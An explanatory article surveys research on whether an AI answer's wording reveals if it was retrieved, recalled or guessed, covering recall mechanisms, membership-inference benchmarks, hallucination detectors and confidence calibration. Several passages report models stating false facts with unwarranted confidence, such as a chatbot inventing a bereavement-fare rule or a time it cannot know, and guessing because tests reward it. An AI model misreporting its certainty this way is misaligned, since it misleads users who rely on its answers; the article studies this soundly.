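# Can you tell from an AI answer's text whether it was retrieved, recalled or assembled on the spot?

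## What are the possible origins of an AI answer?

A large language model, the type of program behind chatbots, AI search tools and coding assistants, writes text in reply to a prompt. Its answer to a factual question may come from a document the system has just fetched, from material the model learned in training, or from an inference or guess it made while writing. The *origin* of an answer is the process that produced it, whatever its wording suggests.

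The origin of an answer can have practical consequences. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) describes how Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that they had 90 days to claim a bereavement fare. No such rule existed, and the airline was liable for the misinformation. The customer had only the *surface text* of the reply, meaning the visible words, including any hedges, citation marks and written-out reasoning. A sentence copied from the airline's policy page could have looked the same.

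### One answer, three routes

*Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov et al., 2026) illustrates its experiments with the question "What is the capital of France?". In one run, the model first receives the sentence "The capital of France is Paris" and answers "Paris". In another, it receives "The capital of Canada is Ottawa", which doesn't help, and still answers "Paris". In a hypothetical third run, the model has no stored answer, but the prompt contains three clues: the capital is Lyon, Marseille or Paris, it is not on the coast, and it is not on the Rhône. The model rules out Marseille and Lyon and answers "Paris".

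If the model takes "Paris" from the supporting sentence, "Paris" is a *retrieved answer*. Its content comes from the *context*, which is everything the model receives when it answers: the prompt, any fetched documents and the results of any tools. With the sentence about Canada, "Paris" is a *recalled answer*, and its content comes from *parametric memory*, the information that training stored inside the model. The answer by elimination is an *assembled answer*, which the model built on the spot and had neither read nor stored.

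Assembled answers include both sound inferences and guesses. Inferring Paris from the three clues is sound because they leave only one city. A model that picked Paris from the list merely because the name is familiar would be right by luck. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland", although it has no relevant knowledge about her. Even this guess draws loosely on training, since the model learned there that Portland is a city, but the model has no stored link between the person and the place.

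In the run with the supporting sentence, the model could have produced "Paris" without any document. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also used false documents, such as "The capital of France is Tokyo", and the models answered "Tokyo". The models were instructed to follow a relevant document even when it contradicted their stored knowledge, and at least 92% of these runs went as expected for each of the four models. So "Paris" probably also came from the document when the document contained it. But the evidence for this comes entirely from a second run with a different input, not from the word "Paris".

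### How a language model writes

A language model generates text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program running the model picks one, often the most probable, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. The procedure is the same for a copied name, a recalled date and an invention, and no step labels the token with its origin.

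The calculation depends on a very large set of numbers called *weights*. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts them so that the model gets a little better at predicting the next token in a huge body of text. Parametric memory is whatever information these adjustments leave in the weights. In ordinary use, the weights stay fixed while the context changes with every prompt.

Between input and output lies a stack of *layers*. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and updates this list at every layer. The list that represents a token at one layer is its *hidden state*. In simplified form, each layer does the following:

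new hidden state = old hidden state + attention update + MLP update

*Attention* brings in information from other tokens. It uses many attention heads in parallel, each with its own weighting of the preceding tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes one token at a time and can add information about it that is stored in the model's weights. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token. Since only attention moves information between positions, researchers can block it between two words and measure how far the probability of the answer falls.

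### Recall from the weights

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, used this kind of blocking to trace how a model recalls a fact. They studied two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, on about 1,200 prompts each that the model completed correctly. One example is "Beats Music is owned by", which the model continues with "Apple". Their account has three steps:

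1. The early layers enrich the hidden state of the subject ("Beats Music") with many facts and associations.
2. Attention carries information about the relation ("is owned by") forward to the last token of the prompt.
3. In the upper layers, attention heads extract the matching attribute ("Apple") from the enriched subject and bring it to the last position, where the model predicts the next token.

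Each part of this account has separate evidence. When Geva and colleagues translated the hidden state for "Iron Man" back into words, the words included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Switching off the early MLP updates in GPT-2 reduced the share of such related words by about 88%. Blocking attention from the last token to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. The extraction step was visible in 68% of the GPT-2 prompts, so the account describes the typical case but doesn't cover about a third of the prompts.

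Later work supports this general account but shows that the details are more complicated. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found that in models based on Qwen, a Chinese model family, early attention contributes more to recall than the MLPs do. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that a model needs to get from "Angela Merkel" to her mother tongue, German. These layers were often not adjacent, and for most facts at least one other set also worked. A fact is therefore not stored in a single place, and a model can lose one path to it and still give the right answer.

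### Copying from the context

Many systems supply the model with documents. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a search component called the retriever fetches passages that seem relevant to the question and places them in the context, and the language model then writes the answer. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) distinguishes this from a second kind of retrieval, in which some attention heads locate information that is already in the context. A RAG system can fetch a good passage and still give a recalled answer if the model doesn't use the passage.

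The copying mechanism is simpler than recall. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes pairs of heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text: if B followed A before, a new A makes B more likely. In larger models, researchers have found *retrieval heads*, which concentrate on an earlier occurrence of the token the model is about to write. According to *DySCO* (2026), they typically make up less than 5% of all heads. In *HeadMem* (2026), disabling 16 of these heads in a Llama model with 1,024 heads lowered its score on a test of looking up items in a long text from 82.5 to 54.4. Disabling 64 lowered the score to 7.1, whereas disabling random sets of 64 heads left a median score of 48.2.

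*From RAGs to rich parameters* (Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024) compared recalling an answer with taking it from a document, using Llama-2 and the smaller Phi-2. With a document in the context, blocking attention to the subject of the question reduced the answer's probability by less than 5%. Blocking attention to the answer word in the document reduced it by about 20% in Llama-2 and 25% in Phi-2. The models mostly took the answer from the document and made little use of recall. However, the documents were short and artificial, and the answer appeared exactly once in each. Real search results are much messier.

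### Mixed origins

Small changes in a document can determine whether a model recalls an answer or copies one from the document. Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, asked the RAG model Atlas for the capital of Sweden. Given the sentence "In 1634, Milan became the official capital of Italy", it answered "Stockholm". Given "Milan became well-known in Sweden since 1634", it answered "Milan" with a probability of 0.98, although the sentence doesn't mention a capital. Their measurements suggest that the model first processes the subject and relation words, which works as a test of relevance, and then copies the candidate answer. This test depends on what the model learned in training about words and their connections. In this sense, every retrieved answer also needs parametric memory, because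 the model could not read the document without it.

Within a longer answer, the origin can change from sentence to sentence. Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024), in *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o a few short statements about the Boeing 717, an airliner. The reply repeated them and added that the aircraft seats up to 117 passengers, which the context did not mention. Across nine models and 200 topics, about 70% of the statements in the answers matched the context when it was long enough, and about 30% went beyond it. Some of the 70% may also have come from memory, because Tao and colleagues counted any statement that followed from the supplied text as contextual, and they chose Wikipedia topics that the models had probably met in training.

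Even a one-word answer can have a mixed origin. "Cristiano Ronaldo played for" has several correct completions unless the prompt includes a year. The answer is Real Madrid for 2010 and Juventus for 2020. The clubs come from the model's weights, while the year that selects between them comes from the prompt. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, found that the year affects the answer by two routes. It changes the hidden state of the player's name, and it also reaches the final position directly. Both routes contributed for most prompts, in proportions that varied with the question.

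Causal dependence therefore describes an answer's origin more accurately than a set of separate categories does. An answer depends on a source to the extent that changing the source would have changed the answer, and it can depend on several sources at once. Dependence is harder to detect when the model has another route to the same answer. If someone deletes the sentence about Paris, the model will probably still answer "Paris" from memory, even though it may have used the sentence while it was there.

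### Truth, support, cause and acknowledgement

Discussions of AI answers often treat four different questions as one: whether the answer is true, whether a source supports it, whether that source caused it, and whether the answer cites its source. The examples from Afendulev and colleagues show that the first three are distinct.

| Document in the context | Answer | True? | Does the document support it? | Did the document cause it? |
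|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is Paris." | Paris | Yes | Yes | Probably, but the answer alone does not settle it |
| "The capital of France is Tokyo." | Tokyo | No | Yes | Yes |
| "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." | Paris | Yes | No | No |

None of these one-word answers includes a source. A model could add "according to the document" to any of them, and that addition might be wrong even where the answer is right. The word *hallucination* also needs a qualifier, because it can mean fluent output that is false, such as "Tokyo", or output that the given sources do not support, such as "Paris" in the table's last row.

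*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes sources that support an answer from sources that cause it. *Corroborative attribution* identifies a source that agrees with the answer, regardless of which model gave it. *Contributive attribution* identifies a source that caused the model to give the answer. For training data, Worledge and colleagues define it by comparing the model with one trained without the source. Suppose a model gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometres. If the model trained without the source gives only "at least 3,000 kilometres", the source contributed to the answer. If it gives 3,475,000 metres, the content is unchanged, so by this test the source did not contribute. Brink and colleagues apply the same idea to the choice between context and parametric memory.

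An article published after the model's training can corroborate the figure for the moon, but it cannot have contributed to that figure unless someone placed the article in the context. Most fact-checking needs only corroboration, but identifying an answer's origin requires establishing what contributed to it, which is much harder.

### Probes and AUROC

Researchers often look for an answer's origin in the model's hidden states, using a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the numbers in a hidden state. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned factor, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Brink and colleagues trained probes on cases where the model had to take a name from a passage and cases where it had to supply the name from memory. The probe then estimates which of the two happened in a new case. A probe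 needs access to the model's hidden states, so someone who sees only the finished answer cannot use one.

A common measure for such detectors is *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For a detector of false answers, AUROC is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen false answer higher than a randomly chosen true one. A value of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1.0 means a perfect ranking. A user can't work out from AUROC alone where to set the threshold for an alarm, or how many alarms will be mistaken.

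Cheang and colleagues report AUROC values for several methods of detecting false answers in a Llama model. The values were between about 0.86 and 0.93 for guesses with little connection to the subject, like the one about Brenda Johnston, but between 0.48 and 0.69 for false answers that rest on a strong association. For example, Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in training text, which can lead a model to write that he was born there rather than in Honolulu. Strong associations also produce correct answers through much the same internal process, so the detectors have little basis for telling the false answers from the correct ones.

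## Does the wording of an answer carry a signal of its origin?

When a model can produce the same words in two ways, as with the copied and the recalled "Paris" in the first section, a reader cannot tell from those words which way it used. A more skilful reader or a better classifier could not tell either, because the text is identical.

*The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to RAG. Retrieved documents often overlap with the training data, so an answer that agrees with its document could also come from memory. Existing checks can catch answers that contradict the document, but not answers from memory that agree with it.

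The argument holds only where both routes produce identical text. Across many answers, a model might phrase recalled facts differently from invented ones, for example by giving more dates. This difference would make one origin more likely than another for a single answer, but wouldn't prove it.

### How much a weak cue is worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows how little a small difference in wording helps. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which it recalls 700 and assembles 300. A precise date appears in 60% of the recalled answers (420) and 55% of the assembled ones (165). So 420 of the 585 answers with a date are recalled. Seeing a date should therefore raise a reader's estimate of the chance of recall from 70% to about 72%. If the answer has no date, the chance falls to about 67%.

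This is an application of Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the cue = odds before the cue × (share of recalled answers with the cue ÷ share of assembled answers with the cue)

The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. A ratio of 1 would mean that the cue provides no evidence either way. For the date, the ratio is 0.60 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.09, and a detector that relied on the date alone would have an AUROC of 0.525. To be 95% sure of recall, the reader would need a ratio of about 8, such as from a phrase that occurs in 40% of recalled answers but only 5% of assembled ones.

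Many weak cues can add up to a strong one if they are independent. About 25 independent cues as weak as the date would be enough for 95%. But dates, figures and full names tend to occur together, often because the question asked for detail, so a reader who counts them separately counts much of the same evidence several times.

The starting odds also matter. If the model recalls only 10% of its answers, the same date raises the chance of recall from 10% to about 11%. Knowing whether a chatbot searches the web before it answers can therefore be more informative than a close reading of its prose. Finding the real shares for a given model would require a large set of answers whose origins are known. Most studies of wording label answers by other properties, such as whether they are true or whether a source supports them.

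### The attribution blind spot study

Yu and colleagues looked for a signal inside the model and compared it with signals closer to the output. They used nine models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and 250 short Wikipedia passages per model from a benchmark called WikiMIA. Half of the passages were *members*, meaning that they were presumably in the models' training data, and half were *non-members*. Each model had to continue a passage twice, once with the full passage in its context and once without it. Yu and colleagues then compared the two runs in three ways:

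1. how far the two generated texts differed in meaning, expressed as a single number;
2. how far the model's probabilities for the next token differed;
3. how far the hidden states moved at each of several layers.

A classifier that combined these measurements could tell members from non-members with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.95, depending on the model. Nearly all of its performance came from the hidden states. Removing the first two measurements changed the AUROC by at most 0.023, and those two alone averaged only 0.58. Yu and colleagues also tried three standard scores based on the probability the model assigns to a passage. For each model, the best of the three reached an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.60, which is not much better than guessing.

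The weak results near the output fit the idea that wording carries little signal, but they don't test it directly. The three standard scores measure the Wikipedia passage, not the model's answer. The other two measurements need a second run for comparison, and one also needs probabilities that the reader never sees. The measure of meaning reduces two whole texts to one number, so it could miss a consistent difference in phrasing.

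A further limitation, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge, is that the classifier predicts whether a passage was in the training data, not which source the model used. A model can read a familiar passage from its context without using memory, and it can respond to a new passage with something it remembers from a similar one. The method therefore detects an average difference between two groups of passages and cannot establish the origin of any single answer.

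### Could dates explain the result?

The members in WikiMIA are older than the non-members, so a classifier might succeed just by detecting when a passage was written. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) tested this with "blind" methods, which don't use a language model. One method looks for the latest date in each passage. It found 52.3% of the members while wrongly flagging 5% of the non-members. A *bag-of-words* classifier, which uses the words in a passage but ignores their order, found 94.7% at the same error rate. The best published method with access to a model had found 43.2%. *Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) repeated the bag-of-words test and obtained an AUROC of 0.97.

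The words of a WikiMIA passage are thus nearly enough to identify its label. Since hidden states represent what a passage is about, a classifier trained on them could use the same cue without detecting any trace of memory. Yu and colleagues' controls don't rule this out. They replaced the non-members with other non-members on topics similar to those of the members, and the AUROC changed by less than 0.06 in the three models they tested. But articles about a 2016 election and a 2023 election share a topic and still differ in date. They also shuffled the labels, which lowered the AUROC to 0.5. This shows that the classifier was not fitting noise, but a classifier that relied on dates would also fall to 0.5 when the labels were shuffled.

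The labels may also be unreliable. Yu and colleagues date the members to before March 2017 and the non-members to after February 2018. Das and colleagues give the limits as January 2017 and January 2023, and explain that the benchmark suits models trained between those dates. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 came out in 2024, so on either account their training data may include some of the supposed non-members. The labels would then partly reflect a passage's age instead of whether it was in the training data.

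On a benchmark called MIMIR, the hidden-state signal disappeared, with an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.55 for the three models that Yu and colleagues tested. They attribute this to MIMIR's members and non-members coming from different collections of text, which confounds the comparison. This is puzzling, because a difference between collections should normally make the two groups easier to separate. Maricato instead describes MIMIR as passages from the official training and test portions of the Pile, a large public text collection. Members and non-members would then differ only in membership. In Maricato's tests on this version, checking dates gave an AUROC of only 0.56 and the bag-of-words classifier 0.65.

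If Maricato's description also fits the passages Yu and colleagues used, their signal disappeared exactly where the date cue did, as the date explanation predicts. However, MIMIR has several parts, and the two studies may have used different ones.

The method did work on a third benchmark, BookMIA, with AUROC values of 0.84 to 0.97. But Das and colleagues point out that the non-members there are books first published in 2023 or later. Their bag-of-words classifier reached 0.91 on BookMIA, and 0.80 when no author appeared in both its training and test data. Dates and related changes in vocabulary could therefore explain much, though not necessarily all, of the signal. A fairer test would use members and non-members from the same months.

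### High scores from text alone

Far more research exists on detecting hallucinations than on detecting origin, and some of it reports that text alone is almost enough. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, examined why. They tested 22 detectors on six benchmarks and added a control that uses no information from the model:

text score = cosine similarity of tfidf(hallucinated answer) and tfidf(reference answer)

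TF-IDF turns a text into a list of word weights, with more weight on words that are rare across the collection. The cosine similarity of two texts is 1 if their weights are in the same proportions and 0 if they share no words. This similarity score reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, a benchmark whose false answers ChatGPT wrote on request. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that a detector with a similar result on HaluEval may be reacting to differences in vocabulary rather than to how the model produced the answer.

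The 0.98 does not show that readers could do the same, because calculating the score requires a reference answer, and a reader who already had one would not need the detector. HaluEval is also in a group of four benchmarks whose prompts contain the answer text. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu had a model answer the HaluEval questions freely, the AUROC of their own detector, which uses hidden states, fell from 0.96 to 0.62.

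For freely generated answers, the paper's summary reports an AUROC of about 0.50 for the text score, and between 0.43 and 0.57 for all 22 detectors on RAGTruth, a benchmark of RAG answers labelled by human experts. The detailed results are less uniform. They include no text score result for RAGTruth, and the text score's AUROC is 0.77 on HaluBench, the other benchmark the paper classes as freely generated. On RAGTruth, one detector reached 0.78, another only 0.39, and one did not apply. The other 19 were between 0.46 and 0.57, so the general conclusion that detection is very hard on RAGTruth still holds.

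A detector could score perfectly on RAGTruth and still be unable to tell where an answer came from. The dataset's labels concern hallucination, which here mainly means that the supplied passages do not support the answer, and a passage can support an answer that did not come from it.

In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, Marín (2026) tested how much the results depend on the way a benchmark obtains its false answers. Marín asked a non-expert to answer 212 questions from memory and paired each wrong answer with a correct one of similar length. Programs that convert text into lists of numbers then measured which answer in each pair was closer to the question. Depending on the program, the correct answer was closer in 88% to 97% of pairs from the HaluEval benchmark, but in only 69% to 78% of pairs with the non-expert's answers, compared with 50% expected by chance.

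Marín attributes the high rates on HaluEval to traces that the instruction to write something false leaves in the text. But when Marín instructed Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write plausible false answers to the same 212 questions, the rate was only 73% to 76%, so the instruction can't be the whole explanation. A simpler explanation is that the false answers in HaluEval differ much more in content from the correct ones. Marín also classes HaluBench among the benchmarks whose false answers a model wrote on request. If that is right, the text score of 0.77 on HaluBench is weak evidence about natural errors.

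The hardest errors to detect kept the form of a correct answer. When asked about GROUP BY, a command that sorts database rows into groups, the non-expert described a way of dividing work among several computers, in the usual style of technical documentation. The detection rate for subjects with fixed templates like this was 57%. When asked how the gene-editing tool CRISPR works, the non-expert described the repair of misfolded proteins, using vocabulary from another part of biology. The rate for subjects like this one was 88%. Precision was not a sign of knowledge either, since a false answer about American retirement accounts included a flat 15% tax on withdrawals and compulsory payouts from age 65. The shortest answers have hardly any style to examine, so "Sydney" and "Canberra" are equally natural replies to a question about Australia's capital.

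### Differences in style

Some stylistic differences do appear on average. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, measured *narrativity*, the degree to which a text resembles a story. They trained a classifier on Reddit posts that experts had labelled as stories or non-stories, and applied it to three sets of dialogue. Responses labelled as hallucinations had the higher average score in all three:

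| Dataset | Who wrote the hallucinated responses | Mean score, hallucinated | Mean score, truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | People and older language models | 0.658 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 0.655 | 0.638 |

Within each group, scores typically varied by 0.14 to 0.19 around the mean, so the groups overlap widely. If the scores followed bell curves, the differences would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.65 for FaithDial and BEGIN, and only 0.53 for HaluEval. HaluEval is the only one of the three in which a chatbot wrote all the hallucinated responses. In the most story-like quarter of HaluEval, the truthful responses even score slightly higher than the hallucinated ones. The FaithDial figures describe how people write when they go beyond their sources, and a model may write differently when it guesses.

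The evidence on length comes from freely generated answers. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares hallucination detectors on three sets of factual questions. A Llama and a Mistral model answered the questions, and another model judged whether the answers were correct. Wrong answers tended to be longer, possibly because one early mistake leads the model to add more false details. Length alone gave an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.73, close to that of some detectors that use hidden states or many repeated answers. But answers the judge labelled as refusals also counted as hallucinations. A refusal is longer than a name or a year, so part of the effect may just be the difference in length between refusals and short answers.

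Marín found the opposite relationship in TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, where truthful answers are longer and more hedged and false ones are short and direct. A classifier that learned this difference reached 0.73. A reader who had learned from the factual questions to suspect long answers would therefore misjudge answers in TruthfulQA. Length reflects the kind of question and the instructions at least as much as how the model found the answer.

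The strongest evidence that wording can carry a signal comes from academic references. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), researchers trained a classifier to separate real references from fabricated ones by features of their text. To see whether it would work on an unfamiliar model, they trained it on references from nine models and tested it on a tenth, repeating this for each of the ten. The AUROC averaged 0.83 and ranged from 0.67 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.92 for GPT-4o-mini.

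These labels also track origin more closely than most. A model is unlikely to guess the authors, title and year of a real article correctly, so a real reference probably came from memory or from the context. A reference to an article that doesn't exist was probably assembled, unless the model copied someone else's mistake. The result therefore suggests that some assembled text looks different from recalled or retrieved text, even when it comes from models that weren't in the classifier's training data.

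It is less clear how far this extends to ordinary answers. A reference has several parts that must fit together, which gives a classifier more evidence than a single name or date. The signal is also partly specific to each model. For Kimi K2.5, the AUROC was 0.135 lower when the classifier had no examples from that model. The comparison also cannot distinguish a real reference that the model recalled from one it copied from a search result, because their text would be the same.

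### Cues that depend on outside knowledge

A cue is much stronger when one of the possible routes could hardly have produced it. For example, Das and colleagues found that research papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February 2023 to contain "GPT-4" or "iccvfinalcopy". OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, and the second term belongs to a conference with a deadline in the same month. If the two months were equally likely beforehand, finding one of these terms in a paper makes March about 96% likely. But the terms help only someone who knows, or has measured, when they came into use.

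Several cues to the origin of an AI answer work in the same way:

| Cue in the answer | What the reader must also know | What it makes unlikely | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct fact from after the model's training | When training ended, and that nobody could have known the fact before then | Recall | Retrieval, inference or a lucky guess |
| An unusual error that also appears in a supplied document | The document and the correct answer | Recall of the correct fact | Retrieval, or recall of the same error |
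| A long exact match with a known document | The document, and whether it was in the context | Assembly | Retrieval or recall |
| A detail that is missing from the context | Everything the model received | Copying | Recall, inference or guessing |

The date of a fact can suggest that a model took it from its context, but not that the model recalled it. If a model whose training ended in 2025 gives the correct score of a football match from 2026, it almost certainly took the score from its context. If it gives the score of a match from 2020, it could have recalled it or looked it up. A model can also recall some facts about events after its training, such as the host city of a later Olympic Games, because the organisers announce it years before.

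The false document about France from the first section is an example of the second cue. A model is very unlikely to answer "Tokyo" from memory, so a reader who knows that the document named Tokyo can be fairly confident that the model followed it. A reader who has only the answer can tell that it is wrong, but not why. The cue is also missing whenever the document is correct, as it usually is in a good search system.

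Models can reproduce training text word for word, so an exact match with a document does not prove that an answer was retrieved. Maricato tested this with 500 documents from the Pile, each containing an email address or a telephone number. Pythia-6.9B, a model trained on the Pile, received the text just before the address or number and generated 32 continuations. For 83 documents (16.6%), at least one continuation contained the exact address or number, and the model did not produce it after text from a different document. Since the prompt did not contain the address or number, these matches are evidence of recall. If the document had been in the context, the model could have copied the same string from it.

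The comparison with a different document matters because some strings are common. The model reproduced 26.7% of the email addresses at least once, but only 21.3% passed this stricter test. It also produced the other 5.4% after unrelated text, so a match with one document did not show that the model had learned the address there. The rate was higher when code or similar material came before the address or number (35.8%) than when ordinary prose did (12.1%).

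Shorter overlaps are weaker evidence. The detector in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) checks whether each word, pair of words and group of three words in an answer also appears in the source document, and counts how many new words occur in a row. This can show where an answer departs from its source. But it requires the document, and ordinary words will match almost any text on the same subject. A faithful paraphrase may also share few words with its source passage.

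Access to the training data can add little to judging whether an answer is correct. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) uses a model with a known training corpus and counts how often the phrases of a question and its answer occur there. On trivia questions, a classifier that used only the model's token probabilities judged 77.3% of answers correctly. Adding the phrase counts raised this to 78.1%, a difference well within the variation between repeated runs. The gains were larger on a harder set of questions. But a phrase can be common in the corpus even if the fact isn't there, as with the false claim that Obama was born in Chicago.

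## Do confident or hedged words show how an answer was produced?

Readers tend to take a confident tone as a sign of knowledge, and hedges such as "probably" or "I think" as a sign of guesswork. Studies of these cues usually compare them with whether the answer was accurate, not with how it was produced.

### Three meanings of confidence

Suppose a model answers a question about the steam engine with "Thomas Newcomen invented the first practical steam engine in 1712." Three different things could be called its confidence:

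- the *token probability*, which is the probability the model gave to "1712" as the next piece of text;
- the *chance of being right*, which is the share of answers like this one that are true;
- the *expressed certainty*, which is how sure the sentence sounds.

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) uses an example sentence to show that an answer's wording may not reflect the model's confidence. The model might be only 60% confident in the answer, yet the sentence contains no hedge.

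Token probability is also an unreliable guide to whether an answer is right. A model can divide its probability between several wordings of one correct answer, or give a high probability to a common mistake. *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA* (2026) ranked the answers a model gave from its weights by average token probability. The share that were right was 1.0% in the lowest tenth and only 24.1% in the highest.

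### Calibration

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, a model that answers 20 questions is perfectly calibrated if it states 90% confidence for ten answers and gets nine of them right, and states 60% confidence for the other ten and gets six right.

If only seven of the answers at 90% had been right, confidence and accuracy would differ by 20 points in that group and by zero in the other. The average over all 20 answers would be 10 points, or 0.10. Researchers call this average the *expected calibration error* (ECE):

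ECE = sum over all groups of (share of answers in the group × difference between confidence and accuracy)

Calibration does not guarantee that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the example of a model that states 60% for every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its percentages don't help anyone choose which answers to believe. AUROC measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

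For the calibrated model with 20 answers, the AUROC is only 0.70. A reader who discarded the ten less confident answers would cut the error rate from 25% to 10% but lose six of the 15 right answers. In a simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, Yona and colleagues found that cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers. They say most published AUROCs for factual questions fall between 0.70 and 0.85.

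### Why prose sounds surer than it should

This is partly because models imitate the text they are trained on. Encyclopedias and textbooks mostly state facts without hedges, and a model can learn that style without learning the facts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A model that spreads its probability thinly over many dates still has to print one of them, and a date with a probability of 1% looks the same in print as one with a probability of 99%.

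Human feedback may add to the problem. After the initial training, developers often have people compare pairs of answers, then train the model to produce the kind they prefer. DeVilling argues that raters favour complete, polished answers and mark down admissions of ignorance. In one of the essay's examples, a chatbot without a clock says it is 3:47 PM in Tokyo, and only admits that it has no access to the time when the user objects. DeVilling supports the argument with chosen examples rather than an experiment on raters.

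Tests create a further incentive. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a model with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten well-known benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose announcing a confidence threshold *t* and deducting *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points for each mistake. For a model with a chance *p* of being right, this gives:

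average score for answering = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

The average score is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 90%, the penalty for a mistake is nine points, so a model that is 80% likely to be right would lose one point on average by answering, and should abstain.

This incentive explains why models guess, but it explains less well why their guesses sound certain. A multiple-choice test records only the chosen letter, so adding a hedge wouldn't change the score. Later training also has mixed effects. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared models before and after instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests. The tuning made token probabilities less calibrated but improved the calibration of hedges and stated percentages.

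### Do hedges and percentages follow accuracy?

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, asked people to rate how confident thousands of hedged sentences sounded, and trained a small program to reproduce the ratings. They then used the program to score the answers of current models to factual questions. The AUROC values below are for SimpleQA, a set of short and difficult questions:

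| Model | Hedges without instructions | Hedges when told to hedge if unsure | Stated percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

The column without instructions is closest to ordinary use. In that column, GPT-5's wording separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Claude Sonnet 4's hedges became useful when the prompt asked for them, but its percentages were useless. A reader therefore needs to know both the model and the prompt to judge how much a missing hedge means. The scores also treat "I don't know" as zero confidence, so refusals can account for part of a high score.

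The confidence percentages that models state have some basis inside the model. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B and two other models form the information behind these numbers while answering, before they write any number, and that this information includes more than token probabilities. But the percentages aren't necessarily accurate. Terranova and colleagues tested 23 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions in seven languages, and stated percentages were the worst calibrated of the signals they compared. The models favoured multiples of five, and sometimes stated less than 25% for a question with four options, where a blind guess has a 25% chance of being right.

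Larger models can do much better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 commercial models on 200 new multiple-choice questions, using the *Brier score*. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. A model that guessed at random and always stated 25% would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Five of the 15 models scored worse than the random guesser.

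Good calibration on one task doesn't carry over to the next. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had models read values from images of charts and tables. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 97.8% confidence on average but was right 84.3% of the time. GPT-5.6-sol stated 97.9% and was right 97.1% of the time. Fable 5 was as accurate as GPT-5.6-sol but stated only 89.3% confidence. A reader who saw "98%" beside an answer would have needed to know which model wrote it to judge how likely the answer was to be right.

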